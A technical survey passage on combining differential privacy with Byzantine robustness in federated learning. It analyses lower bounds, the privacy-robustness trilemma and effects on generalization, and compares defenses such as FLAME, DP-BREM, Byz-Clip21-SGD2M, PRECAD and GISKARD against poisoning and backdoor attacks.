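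Their protocol assigns each client a public random direction. The client reports one noisy bit indicating whether its update points along that direction or against it. The server multiplies each direction by the corrected bit, scales the result up and averages. A malicious client trying to push the model in a chosen direction can only pick the more helpful of the two signs. Its average contribution in that direction is $(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ times that of an honest client whose full-length update points the same way. This ratio is 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as shown in the last column of the table.

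With ordinary Gaussian noise, each client sends a complete noisy vector. At a noise multiplier of 1 and a million parameters, honest vectors have a length of about $1{,}000S$. A malicious client can send a vector of that length pointing entirely in its chosen direction. The attackers in Qi and colleagues' paper did this by matching the norm of honest clients' noisy updates. Much of the damage therefore came from letting clients choose their own noise. The one-bit protocol would have limited that damage, with random error of a similar order when all clients are honest.

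The lower bound applies to federated learning with some restrictions. It covers a single round, whereas training is interactive because each new model depends on earlier updates. It also assumes that $\varepsilon$ protects the client's whole update. Under sample-level privacy, a client with 500 images sends a message that reveals much more about its data as a whole, so the server has to amplify it less. Finally, the bound is on the error in the average update, which doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate.

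The attacker must also be able to alter the messages. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Li and others that local privacy and robustness don't interfere with each other if attackers can falsify their data only before the program randomizes it. This fits the survey example, in which someone who lied this way counted as one person at every $\varepsilon$.

### When noise spreads the updates too widely

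Theorists first approached the training problem by asking whether existing robust rules still came with a guarantee once clients added noise. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, examined a condition that the standard proofs rely on. Let $g$ be the gradient that an honest client computes from a random batch of its data. The guarantee holds if the spread of these gradients is small compared with the length of their average:

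$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \mathbb{E}g \rVert^2}}{\lVert \mathbb{E}g \rVert} \;\le\; \kappa(m, a)$$

The limit $\kappa$ depends on the rule and falls as the malicious share grows. MDA, one of the most tolerant rules, averages the $m - a$ gradients that lie closest together. Its limit is $(m-a)/(\sqrt{8}\,a)$, which is about 3.2 when 10% of clients are malicious and 0.43 when 45% are.

Privacy noise with standard deviation $s$ per parameter adds $ds^2$ to the squared spread. For a batch of $b$ examples, $s$ is proportional to $1/(b\varepsilon)$, so the spread from noise grows with $\sqrt{d}/(b\varepsilon)$. The average gradient can't grow to match, because clipping limits its length. For MDA, the condition can hold only if

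$$\frac{a}{m} \le \frac{Cb}{8\sqrt{d} + Cb}, \qquad C = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}$$

This is the most favourable case, in which all honest gradients are identical before noise is added and have the largest norm that clipping allows. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the privacy of one example in a single training step.

Guerraoui and colleagues apply the result to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, and conclude that each client would need batches of more than 5,000 examples. Their estimate leaves out the constants. With $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives a maximum of about 3% malicious clients at a batch size of 5,000 and below 0.1% at a batch size of 128. Tolerating 10% would require a batch size of about 17,000.

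Other aggregation rules have similar problems. Krum and the median need a batch size that grows with $\sqrt{md}$, so adding clients requires larger batches. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, tolerates a share of malicious clients on the order of $b^2/(d+b^2)$.

Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule can still work when the condition is violated. They used the condition because they knew of no other way to establish this kind of robustness. Allouah and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, later described the underlying robustness criterion as restrictive.

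Their experiment still found a conflict, even in a model with only 69 parameters. Eleven clients trained the model to recognise phishing websites, and up to five of them attacked. The server used MDA to combine their updates.

| Batch size | Noise without an attack | Attack without noise | Noise and an attack together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Little effect | Little effect | Noticeably weaker protection |
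| 500 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

At a batch size of 10, the noise significantly disrupted training even without an attack. The formula is consistent with the result at a batch size of 50, where it allows at most 17% malicious clients even with $\varepsilon$ close to 1, while the experiment had 45%. Larger batches resolved the conflict, but a batch of 500 examples was 50 times the size the model needed without noise or an attack.

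Guerraoui and colleagues also studied the training error for strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction from a single minimum. After $T$ steps with a rule that meets their criterion, the error can be of the order of

$$\frac{d \ln(1/\delta)}{T b^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

Without privacy noise, it falls as $1/T$ and doesn't depend on $d$. According to the formula, longer training can make up for the noise if $\varepsilon$, the privacy loss of one step, stays fixed. But keeping the total loss fixed requires shrinking $\varepsilon$ roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which cancels the benefit.

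The lower half of the proof analyses a hypothetical rule that passes on one honest client's gradient at each step, although the paper presents this as a result for any robust rule. A rule that averages many honest gradients can cancel much of the noise, so the proof shows that the error can be this large, but not that it must be for every rule.

### The trilemma

Allouah and colleagues did prove a lower bound for every rule, including interactive ones that adapt their questions over many rounds. In their setting, all $m$ clients take part throughout and each holds $n_i$ examples. The messages between each honest client and the server must protect every single example, and the server must tolerate $a < m/2$ malicious clients without knowing which they are. The training error is then at least of the order of

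$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 m n_i^2} \;+\; \frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n_i^2} \;+\; \frac{a}{m}\,G^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $G$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ. More precisely, $G^2$ limits the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. One example can move a client's average by about $1/n_i$, so the client needs noise of about $1/(\varepsilon n_i)$ per parameter. The squared length of that noise grows with $d$, and averaging over $m$ clients divides it by $m$.

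The last term comes from robustness alone and remains even with unlimited data. Suppose $G = 1$ and 10 out of 100 clients send gradients about 3.3 away from the rest. The server should ignore these clients if they are attackers, but include them if they are honest hospitals with unusual patients, which would move the correct average by 0.33. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least 0.17 in one of them. The squared error is of order $(a/m)G^2$, and no robust rule can avoid it.

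The middle term appears only when training must be both private and robust. Noise makes honest clients' updates differ more than their data would, and attackers can hide within that extra spread. In any one direction, the noise has variance of about $1/(\varepsilon^2 n_i^2)$, which replaces $G^2$. The number of parameters does not appear because an attacker who pushes in one direction benefits only from the spread in that direction.

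Combining privacy with robustness unavoidably adds error, but for large models it adds little to the already large error from privacy alone. The middle term, which represents the added error, is $a/d$ times the first, which represents the error from privacy. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a million parameters, the first term is $10{,}000/(\varepsilon^2 n_i^2)$ and the middle one is $0.1/(\varepsilon^2 n_i^2)$.

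A poorly chosen rule can make the joint error much larger. According to Allouah and colleagues, the guarantees for the median of each parameter and for the geometric median have an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term. In the example, this raises the term to $100{,}000/(\varepsilon^2 n_i^2)$, ten times the error from privacy alone. Their rule, SMEA, avoids the extra factor by averaging the group of $m - a$ updates whose largest variance along any direction is smallest.

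### What the trilemma proof assumes

The lower bound concerns a simple task, finding the average of the honest clients' data under squared error. Its proof also requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2m\ln(n_i+1)}}$$

With 100 clients and 500 examples each, the theorem covers only $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007, far stricter than in any of the attack experiments described earlier. The formula may well describe larger $\varepsilon$ too.

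The matching upper bound, which shows that an algorithm can reach this error, assumes strongly convex losses and gradients of limited length. Both can hold only if the parameters stay within a bounded region, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss keeps growing with distance from the minimum. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. It requires a smooth loss, which can be non-convex like those of neural networks, and random gradient errors that are rarely extreme.

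Islamov and colleagues point out that the published error guarantee for a method called DP-BREM contradicts the known lower bound. Its formula multiplies the error added by privacy by the fraction of clients that are malicious, so with no malicious clients, privacy would add no error at any $\varepsilon$. They trace the contradiction to an unrealistic assumption that certain running averages of the clients' gradients are independent and identically distributed.

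### Test error and the effect of more noise

The trilemma concerns error on the clients' training data, but a model also has to work on new data. The generalization error is the difference between the model's error on new data and its error on the training data. One way to bound it is through stability, which is the most that the expected loss on any test input can change when one honest training example is replaced.

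Malicious clients worsen stability even without privacy noise. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares false data with altered updates under SMEA. For convex losses, false data worsen stability by an amount of order $a/(m-a)$. Altered updates can worsen it by an amount of order $\sqrt{a/(m-2a)}$ if at least a third of the clients are malicious. With 49 malicious clients out of 100, these expressions are about 1 and 5. A large malicious minority can therefore damage this algorithm's stability provably more by altering updates than by falsifying data.

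Byzantine clients can change their attack during training, whereas clients that poison their data must choose the false examples before training starts. In the proof, the Byzantine clients watch the honest gradients, notice that one example has changed and switch to a different attack.

Local privacy noise makes such a change harder for attackers to notice, but it also helps them hide. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same four researchers, works out which effect is stronger. In its analysis, attackers first use the honest clients' noisy gradients to guess whether a particular example is in the training data. If they conclude that it is, they send an update designed to get past SMEA. The effect on stability is at least the probability of a correct detection times the damage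 that follows.

With little noise, the attackers can still tell fairly reliably whether the example is there. Adding noise then mainly widens the spread of honest gradients, which lets SMEA accept a more harmful update, so stability worsens in proportion to the noise. With a lot of noise, the attackers can rarely tell whether the example is there. Stability then improves again, because the analysis assumes that the loss has a maximum, which limits how much damage the attackers can do when they do detect the example.

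The improvement at high noise follows from differential privacy itself, so it holds for any differentially private algorithm. Replacing one example can change the expected loss by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$ times the maximum loss. If $\delta$ is negligible, this limit is about 11% of the maximum at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Boudou and colleagues proved the worsening at low noise only for SMEA with convex losses and clients that use all their data at every step, so another robust rule might behave differently.

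They tested the prediction with seven clients, one of them malicious, and 200 examples per honest client. They used few clients because the computation SMEA requires rises steeply with the number of clients. In each round, the attacker searched for the most damaging update that SMEA would still accept. They varied the noise by a factor of 256, which at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ corresponds to values of $\varepsilon$ from about 27 down to 0.1.

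In tests of logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the generalization error first rose roughly in proportion to the noise and then fell, both on artificial data and on MNIST. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar but less regular pattern, although the theory doesn't cover this case. On the artificial data, the error also rose and then fell with two or three malicious clients, and the attack became much stronger when three of the seven clients were malicious. Individual runs varied so widely that the pattern appeared only in averages over many datasets and random seeds.

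Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalization worse. The improvement in generalization at stronger privacy doesn't mean the model is more accurate, since a model that has learned nothing performs equally badly on training and test data and so has zero generalization error. In the trilemma bound, the part of the training error due to privacy grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold raises it a hundredfold.

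## Defenses that combine clipping, noise and filtering

When clients add noise before the server compares their updates, honest updates differ more from each other, so malicious ones can go unnoticed. If clients trust the server to see their updates without noise, it can avoid this problem by comparing the updates first and adding noise last. Otherwise, the server has to compare noisy updates or use cryptography to share the comparison with other parties.

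### Filtering before clipping and noise

Earlier sections treated FLAME as a detector, but it also clips and adds noise once it has removed suspicious updates. In each round, the server takes three steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that marks isolated points as outliers. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and the server discards everything outside it.
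2. It takes the median length of all updates, including the discarded ones, as the clipping bound $S_t$ and clips the remaining updates to that length.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to every parameter.

Scaling up an update doesn't change its angle, so the filter can't detect the scaling, and clipping has to limit the update's size. An attacker can pass the filter by keeping its update close to the honest ones, but that weakens the backdoor and leaves less of it for the noise to remove.

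*FLAME* tested how much noise each combination of steps needs, using a model that detects attacks on household devices from their network traffic. Of the 100 clients, 40 were malicious. The table gives backdoor accuracy first, then ordinary accuracy.

| Noise per parameter | Noise alone | With filtering | With filtering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
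| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone completely removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. With clipping, noise and filtering combined, a tenth of that noise was enough. But the filter had already stopped the backdoor at the lowest noise level, so this test doesn't show whether the noise was needed.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of a backdoor designed to look inconspicuous from 81.9% to 0% and kept ordinary accuracy at 91.9%. Clipping and noise without the filter also stopped this backdoor, but accuracy fell to 78.9%. Against the rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues, FLAME cut the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell by five points. The largest model, a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, had about 20 million parameters and lost only 0.3 points of ordinary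 accuracy.

The noise mattered more against attackers who knew the defense. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each mixed a different share of false data, between 5% and 20%, into its training set, so that no clear gap separated malicious updates from honest ones. The reported rates imply that the filter kept all 80 attackers and only about 40 of the 120 honest clients. The backdoor worked 100% of the time with filtering alone and 0% of the time with clipping and noise added, although attackers still supplied about two thirds of the updates being averaged.

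FLAME's filter discards updates from honest clients with unusual data. On Reddit, only 22% of the updates it discarded were malicious. FLAME also requires an honest majority, and its filter accepted every update when exactly half of the clients were malicious.

### Does FLAME's noise protect privacy?

FLAME takes its noise level from the textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

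and *FLAME* presents a theorem that a sufficiently private model is free of backdoors. The formula alone doesn't make training differentially private. It requires a clipping bound that doesn't depend on private data, but $S_t$ is the exact median of the clients' update lengths, so the amount of noise itself reveals something about them. One client can also tip the clustering and change which other updates count. That could move the average by up to $2S_t$, while the formula allows for a change of $S_t$. The formula also covers only one round, and privacy loss adds up over training.

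The theorem's claim is too strong as well. Differential privacy limits how far attackers can shift the probability of an outcome, but it doesn't reduce the shift to zero. The proof also uses $S_t$ in place of the model's true sensitivity, which the paper justifies mathematically only for linear models.

The noise in the experiments must also have been far below what the formula requires for strong privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8. The CIFAR-10 network has 2.7 million parameters, so the noise vector would be about 8,000 times as long as the longest clipped update, and no model would stay 91.9% accurate with that much noise. FLAME's noise is therefore closer to the "weak" differential privacy of Sun and colleagues.

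### Using each client's history

FLAME evaluates each round separately, so it may never detect an attacker whose updates always stay within the spread of honest clients' updates. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) uses clients' past behaviour instead. It is designed for groups, such as hospitals, that trust the server and want to protect individual records.

Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

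$$v_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,v_{t-1}$$

Suppose an honest client's gradients vary randomly from round to round with standard deviation $s$. The standard deviation of its momentum settles at

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

which is $0.23s$ for $\beta = 0.9$. A push that stays the same in every round passes through the average at full strength. Compared with the honest spread, it becomes about 4.4 times as large. A persistent attacker therefore has to push more gently to stay hidden. If it keeps changing direction instead, its pushes largely cancel out.

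Momentum also averages out some of the privacy noise that clients add themselves, but not nearly enough for large models. With a million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as a clipped update, and momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ shortens it only by a factor of 4.4.

The server in DP-BREM combines the momenta with centred clipping. It measures each client's distance from the previous combined momentum $V_{t-1}$ and clips the difference:

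$$V_t = V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}(v_{i,t} - V_{t-1},\, S) + \text{noise}\right)$$

A simplified case shows what this does to a steady attack. Let all honest clients send the same momentum while $a$ attackers always push by the full $S$ in one direction. The combined momentum drifts towards the attackers until the honest clients pull it back just as hard, which happens at a distance of

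$$\frac{aS}{m-a}$$

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, that is $0.25S$. If attackers are in the majority, the honest clients can no longer offset their push. The limited drift still moves the model a little every round, so a patient attacker could still build a backdoor that honest data don't contradict.

### Privacy and accuracy with momentum

For privacy, each client clips every record's gradient to length at most $R$ and averages the clipped gradients over a batch of about $b$ records. One record can change this average by at most $R/b$. The momentum is a running average of these batch averages, with weights that add up to 1, so one record can change it by at most $R/b$ too, however many batches the record appears in. The server scales its noise to this bound and adds it after clipping.

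Gu and colleagues compare this with a version in which clients add noise to their gradients before computing momentum. If $\rho$ is the honest spread and $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ the length of the noise, the two error bounds grow in proportion to

$$(\rho + \sigma\sqrt{d})\sqrt{1+a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\sqrt{1 + a + \sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

for client noise and server noise respectively. With $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 24$, three attackers double the first bound from 25 to 50 but raise the second only from 5 to 5.3. The second formula rests on the independence assumption that Islamov and colleagues criticise, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

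Those experiments support the same ordering. As the share of attackers rose, accuracy fell sharply when clients added the noise and much less under DP-BREM. Without an attack, DP-BREM was about as accurate as ordinary private training, and it took 8–16% more computing time than training without privacy or robustness.

The right clipping bound depended on the attack. The next table gives accuracy on FEMNIST at $\varepsilon = 4$ under two attacks. In inner-product manipulation, the attackers send the honest average with its direction reversed. In "manipulating the Byzantine", they send updates close to honest ones to avoid detection.

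| Attack | $S = 0.5$ | $S = 1$ | $S = 2$ | $S = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 10% malicious | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 20% malicious | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Manipulating the Byzantine, 10% malicious | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Manipulating the Byzantine, 20% malicious | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

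A tight bound works best against the inconspicuous attack, but it also limits how much honest clients can correct the damage from a crude one. The server's operator doesn't know which attack to expect. With $S = 1$, the best value without an attack, malicious clients making up 20% of the total could cut accuracy by more than half.

Stronger privacy can also cancel the benefit of momentum. At $\varepsilon = 2$ on FEMNIST, DP-BREM did worse than ordinary private training with clipped gradients. Gu and colleagues suggest that with momentum, the model learns less from each new round, so the noise has a larger effect. All of these tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how well DP-BREM stops backdoors.

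### Clipping differences under local privacy

Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, the method of Islamov and colleagues, doesn't need a trusted server. Each client computes its momentum $v_i$ and keeps a memory $h_i$ of what it has already reported. It sends the clipped difference between them, with noise:

$$c_i = \mathrm{clip}(v_i - h_i,\, S) + \text{noise}$$

The client then adds a fraction $\hat\beta$ of the clipped difference to $h_i$. The server keeps its own copy of each client's memory, adds the same fraction of that client's noisy message to it, and combines the copies with a robust rule such as a median.

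This removes much of the distortion that clipping causes for unusual clients. If a client has a constant gradient of length 10 and the bound is 1, ordinary clipping shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its length every round. If the client reports differences instead and $\hat\beta = 1$, the memory matches the gradient after ten rounds, and clipping no longer has any effect.

However, each round adds new noise, which accumulates in the server's copy. The method uses a second momentum to limit this. With $\hat\beta = 1$, the copy contains about 32 times the noise of a single message after 1,000 rounds. With $\hat\beta = 0.01$, it contains about a third of one message's noise, but the memory needs roughly 1,000 rounds instead of ten to catch up with the same gradient.

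The convergence proof doesn't assume convexity, a limit on gradient length, independent and identically distributed client momenta, or a server with its own dataset. It covers any robust aggregation rule that meets a standard condition, and its error bound holds with high probability rather than only on average. The proof allows malicious clients to send anything, so it still holds if they skip the clipping or the noise.

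The guarantee is weak for large models, though. With $h$ honest clients among $N$, and up to constants, the bound grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{h}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k\,d}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

The first term comes from privacy, the last from the attackers and the middle one from both. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the middle term is three times the first. Islamov and colleagues call the analysis essentially tight because its form resembles that of the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues. This resemblance doesn't rule out a better method, because the joint term in the lower bound doesn't grow with $d$.

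The privacy definition protects one training example, but because the client clips its whole message, the same noise also limits what the message reveals about all of the client's data. The required noise is large. For $\varepsilon = 3$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 rounds, the experimental formula gives a standard deviation of about $36S$ in every parameter.

Islamov and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST, with 20 honest clients and $\varepsilon$ between 3 and 23. The attackers used either inner-product manipulation or false labels. The new method matched or beat two alternatives, including one from Allouah and colleagues, but the attackers did not adapt either attack to the defense.

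The design suits hospitals better than phones because every client must report in every round, and the server would have to store a trillion numbers for a million phones and a million parameters. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, shows that clipping gradient differences can give robustness when only some clients take part in each round, but combining that result with privacy noise would be a separate problem.

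### Checking uploads against the expected noise

One advantage of heavy local noise is that the server knows the noise's distribution. A 2023 defense by Xiang and others uses this knowledge to test whether each upload fits that distribution.

Suppose each client clips its update to length $S$ and adds noise of standard deviation $S$ to each of a million parameters. Nearly every honest upload then has a length within about 0.2% of $1{,}000S$, and its values follow a bell curve. A server that checks both the length and the distribution of values would reject an ordinary update sent without noise. It would also reject a noiseless update scaled up to the expected length, as in the attack by Qi and colleagues, unless its values followed the same curve.

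An attacker who knows these two checks can pass them by drawing proper noise and then choosing each value's sign to match the change the backdoor requires. If the backdoor requires about as many increases as decreases, the upload's length and the bell curve of its values stay the same. For a backdoor that changes every parameter by the same amount, the upload pushes about $800S$ in the attacker's direction, while an honest client is limited to $S$.

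To detect this, the server needs a rough estimate of the direction of honest clients' updates. According to Islamov and colleagues, the method of Xiang and others relies on a non-private dataset held outside the clients to better estimate the true gradient. They add that the method's theory covers only strongly convex losses and a single attack model.

Colluding clients can defeat any test that examines one upload at a time. In the collusion attack from *Your Privacy My Cloak*, the group's noise cancels out, but each attacker's noise is slightly smaller than an honest client's. Four attackers can correct this by multiplying their noise by 1.15, which makes each upload indistinguishable from an honest one when examined alone.

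Comparing uploads can expose a small group of clients whose noise vectors add up to zero. If $g$ such vectors have equal length, the cosines between them average $-1/(g-1)$, or $-0.33$ for four clients. Chance variation with a million parameters is only about 0.001. Krum and FLAME favour updates that are close together, so they don't specifically check for negative cosines. In a group of 1,000, each pair's cosine would differ from that of honest pairs by no more than chance variation, although a server could still look for a pattern across many pairs.

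### Clipping and noise without a trusted server

Cryptography can let several parties run a defense together without any of them seeing the updates. In one version of FLAME, two servers each hold a random-looking share of every update and run the filtering together. This version uses a simpler clustering algorithm because HDBSCAN would take too much computation. The updates stay hidden only if the servers don't collude, and FLAME's noise still doesn't guarantee privacy for the finished model.

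Gu and colleagues extend DP-BREM in a similar direction with DP-BREM+, which needs only one server. The clients clip their own differences and use the EIFFeL protocol to prove that they did. They then generate the noise together so that nobody knows or controls it, and nobody can omit it or disguise a backdoor as noise. The privacy guarantee holds against a server that breaks the rules to learn clients' data, provided that most clients are honest. Gu and colleagues left the cryptography out of their experiments because it wouldn't change the accuracy, so they didn't measure its overhead. EIFFeL requires heavy communication, so the design is more plausible for ten hospitals than for a thousand phones.

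*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021), an earlier design by the same three researchers, uses two servers. Each client clips its records' gradients and then its whole update, and sends one share of the update to each server. The servers jointly check the update's length and then add noise to the sum of the updates. Because they check before adding noise, they can enforce the bound without the slack that noisy updates would require. A malicious client could skip clipping individual records' gradients, but this would endanger only the privacy of its own records.

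If either of PRECAD's servers might collude with dishonest clients, each adds the full amount of noise, so the total is 1.41 times what a trusted server would add. Unlike in distributed differential privacy, this total doesn't depend on how many clients collude. PRECAD's privacy guarantee covers single records, and the bound on updates gives a weaker guarantee for a client's whole dataset. Gu and colleagues use the weaker guarantee to limit the effect of poisoning, and in their backdoor experiments the noise made the model more robust. But PRECAD doesn't check the direction of an update, so a backdoored update within the bound is still included in the average.

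### A private median without a server

GISKARD (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a median for each parameter and needs no central server. Medians are hard to make private directly because changing one value can move a median more than an average. In an example from DP-BREM, changing the 5 in the list 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 to 4 moves the average by 0.2 but the median by 1. A longer list reduces the change in the average but not the change in the median. When Gu and colleagues added noise to a median, accuracy was poor even without attackers.

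Touat and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to counts. To find the median of a parameter between −1 and 1, the participants first count how many of their values are at most 0. If more than half are, the search continues between −1 and 0, and otherwise between 0 and 1. Ten such counts locate the median to within 0.002. One participant can change a count by at most 1, whatever its value, so a small amount of noise protects each count.

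Small committees, arranged in a tree, count the answers and use secure computation to keep individual answers hidden. They check that every answer is 0 or 1 and add the noise before revealing a total. Attackers can still lie, but honest answers contain no noise that would make the lies harder to detect. If a quarter of the participants always claim to have high values, the median moves to about the 67th percentile of the honest values. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of participants be malicious.

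This does give differential privacy, at the user level. The cost appears when one guarantee has to cover a whole model, since a participant answers questions about every parameter. Suppose a million parameters share a budget of $\rho = 1$ for one round, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.4 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. With ten questions per parameter, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of

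$$\sqrt{\frac{10 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 1}} \approx 2{,}236$$

That is an error of 0.2% among a million participants but 22% among 10,000, and a 22% error would make the median almost useless. Further rounds need more noise or a larger privacy budget.

Touat and colleagues ran experiments with up to a million participants and cut the maximum communication load per participant by almost three orders of magnitude compared with the closest alternative. But the median that blocks rare-word backdoors also prevents the model from learning words that only a few people use.

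### Comparing the designs

| Design | Whom clients must trust | What the privacy guarantee covers | Who adds the noise | Malicious clients tolerated | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The server, or two servers that don't collude | No formal guarantee | The server | Fewer than half | Word prediction with 20 million parameters; backdoors, including adaptive attacks |
| DP-BREM | The server | One record | The server | Fewer than half | CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST; attacks on accuracy, some built to evade detection |
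| DP-BREM+ | A majority of clients | One record | All clients jointly | Fewer than half | Same accuracy results as DP-BREM; cryptography not run |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Nobody else | One record | Each client | Fewer than half | MNIST; two fixed attacks on accuracy |
| PRECAD | Two servers that don't collude | One record, and more weakly a whole client | Both servers | No fixed limit, but each adds to the possible damage | Backdoors |
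| GISKARD | More than three quarters of participants | A whole client | Committees of participants | Fewer than a quarter | Four datasets; up to a million participants |

FLAME has the most extensive tests against backdoor attackers who know the defense, but its noise provides no formal privacy guarantee. DP-BREM and Byz-Clip21-SGD2M provide one, but their main experiments measured damage to overall accuracy rather than the success of backdoors.
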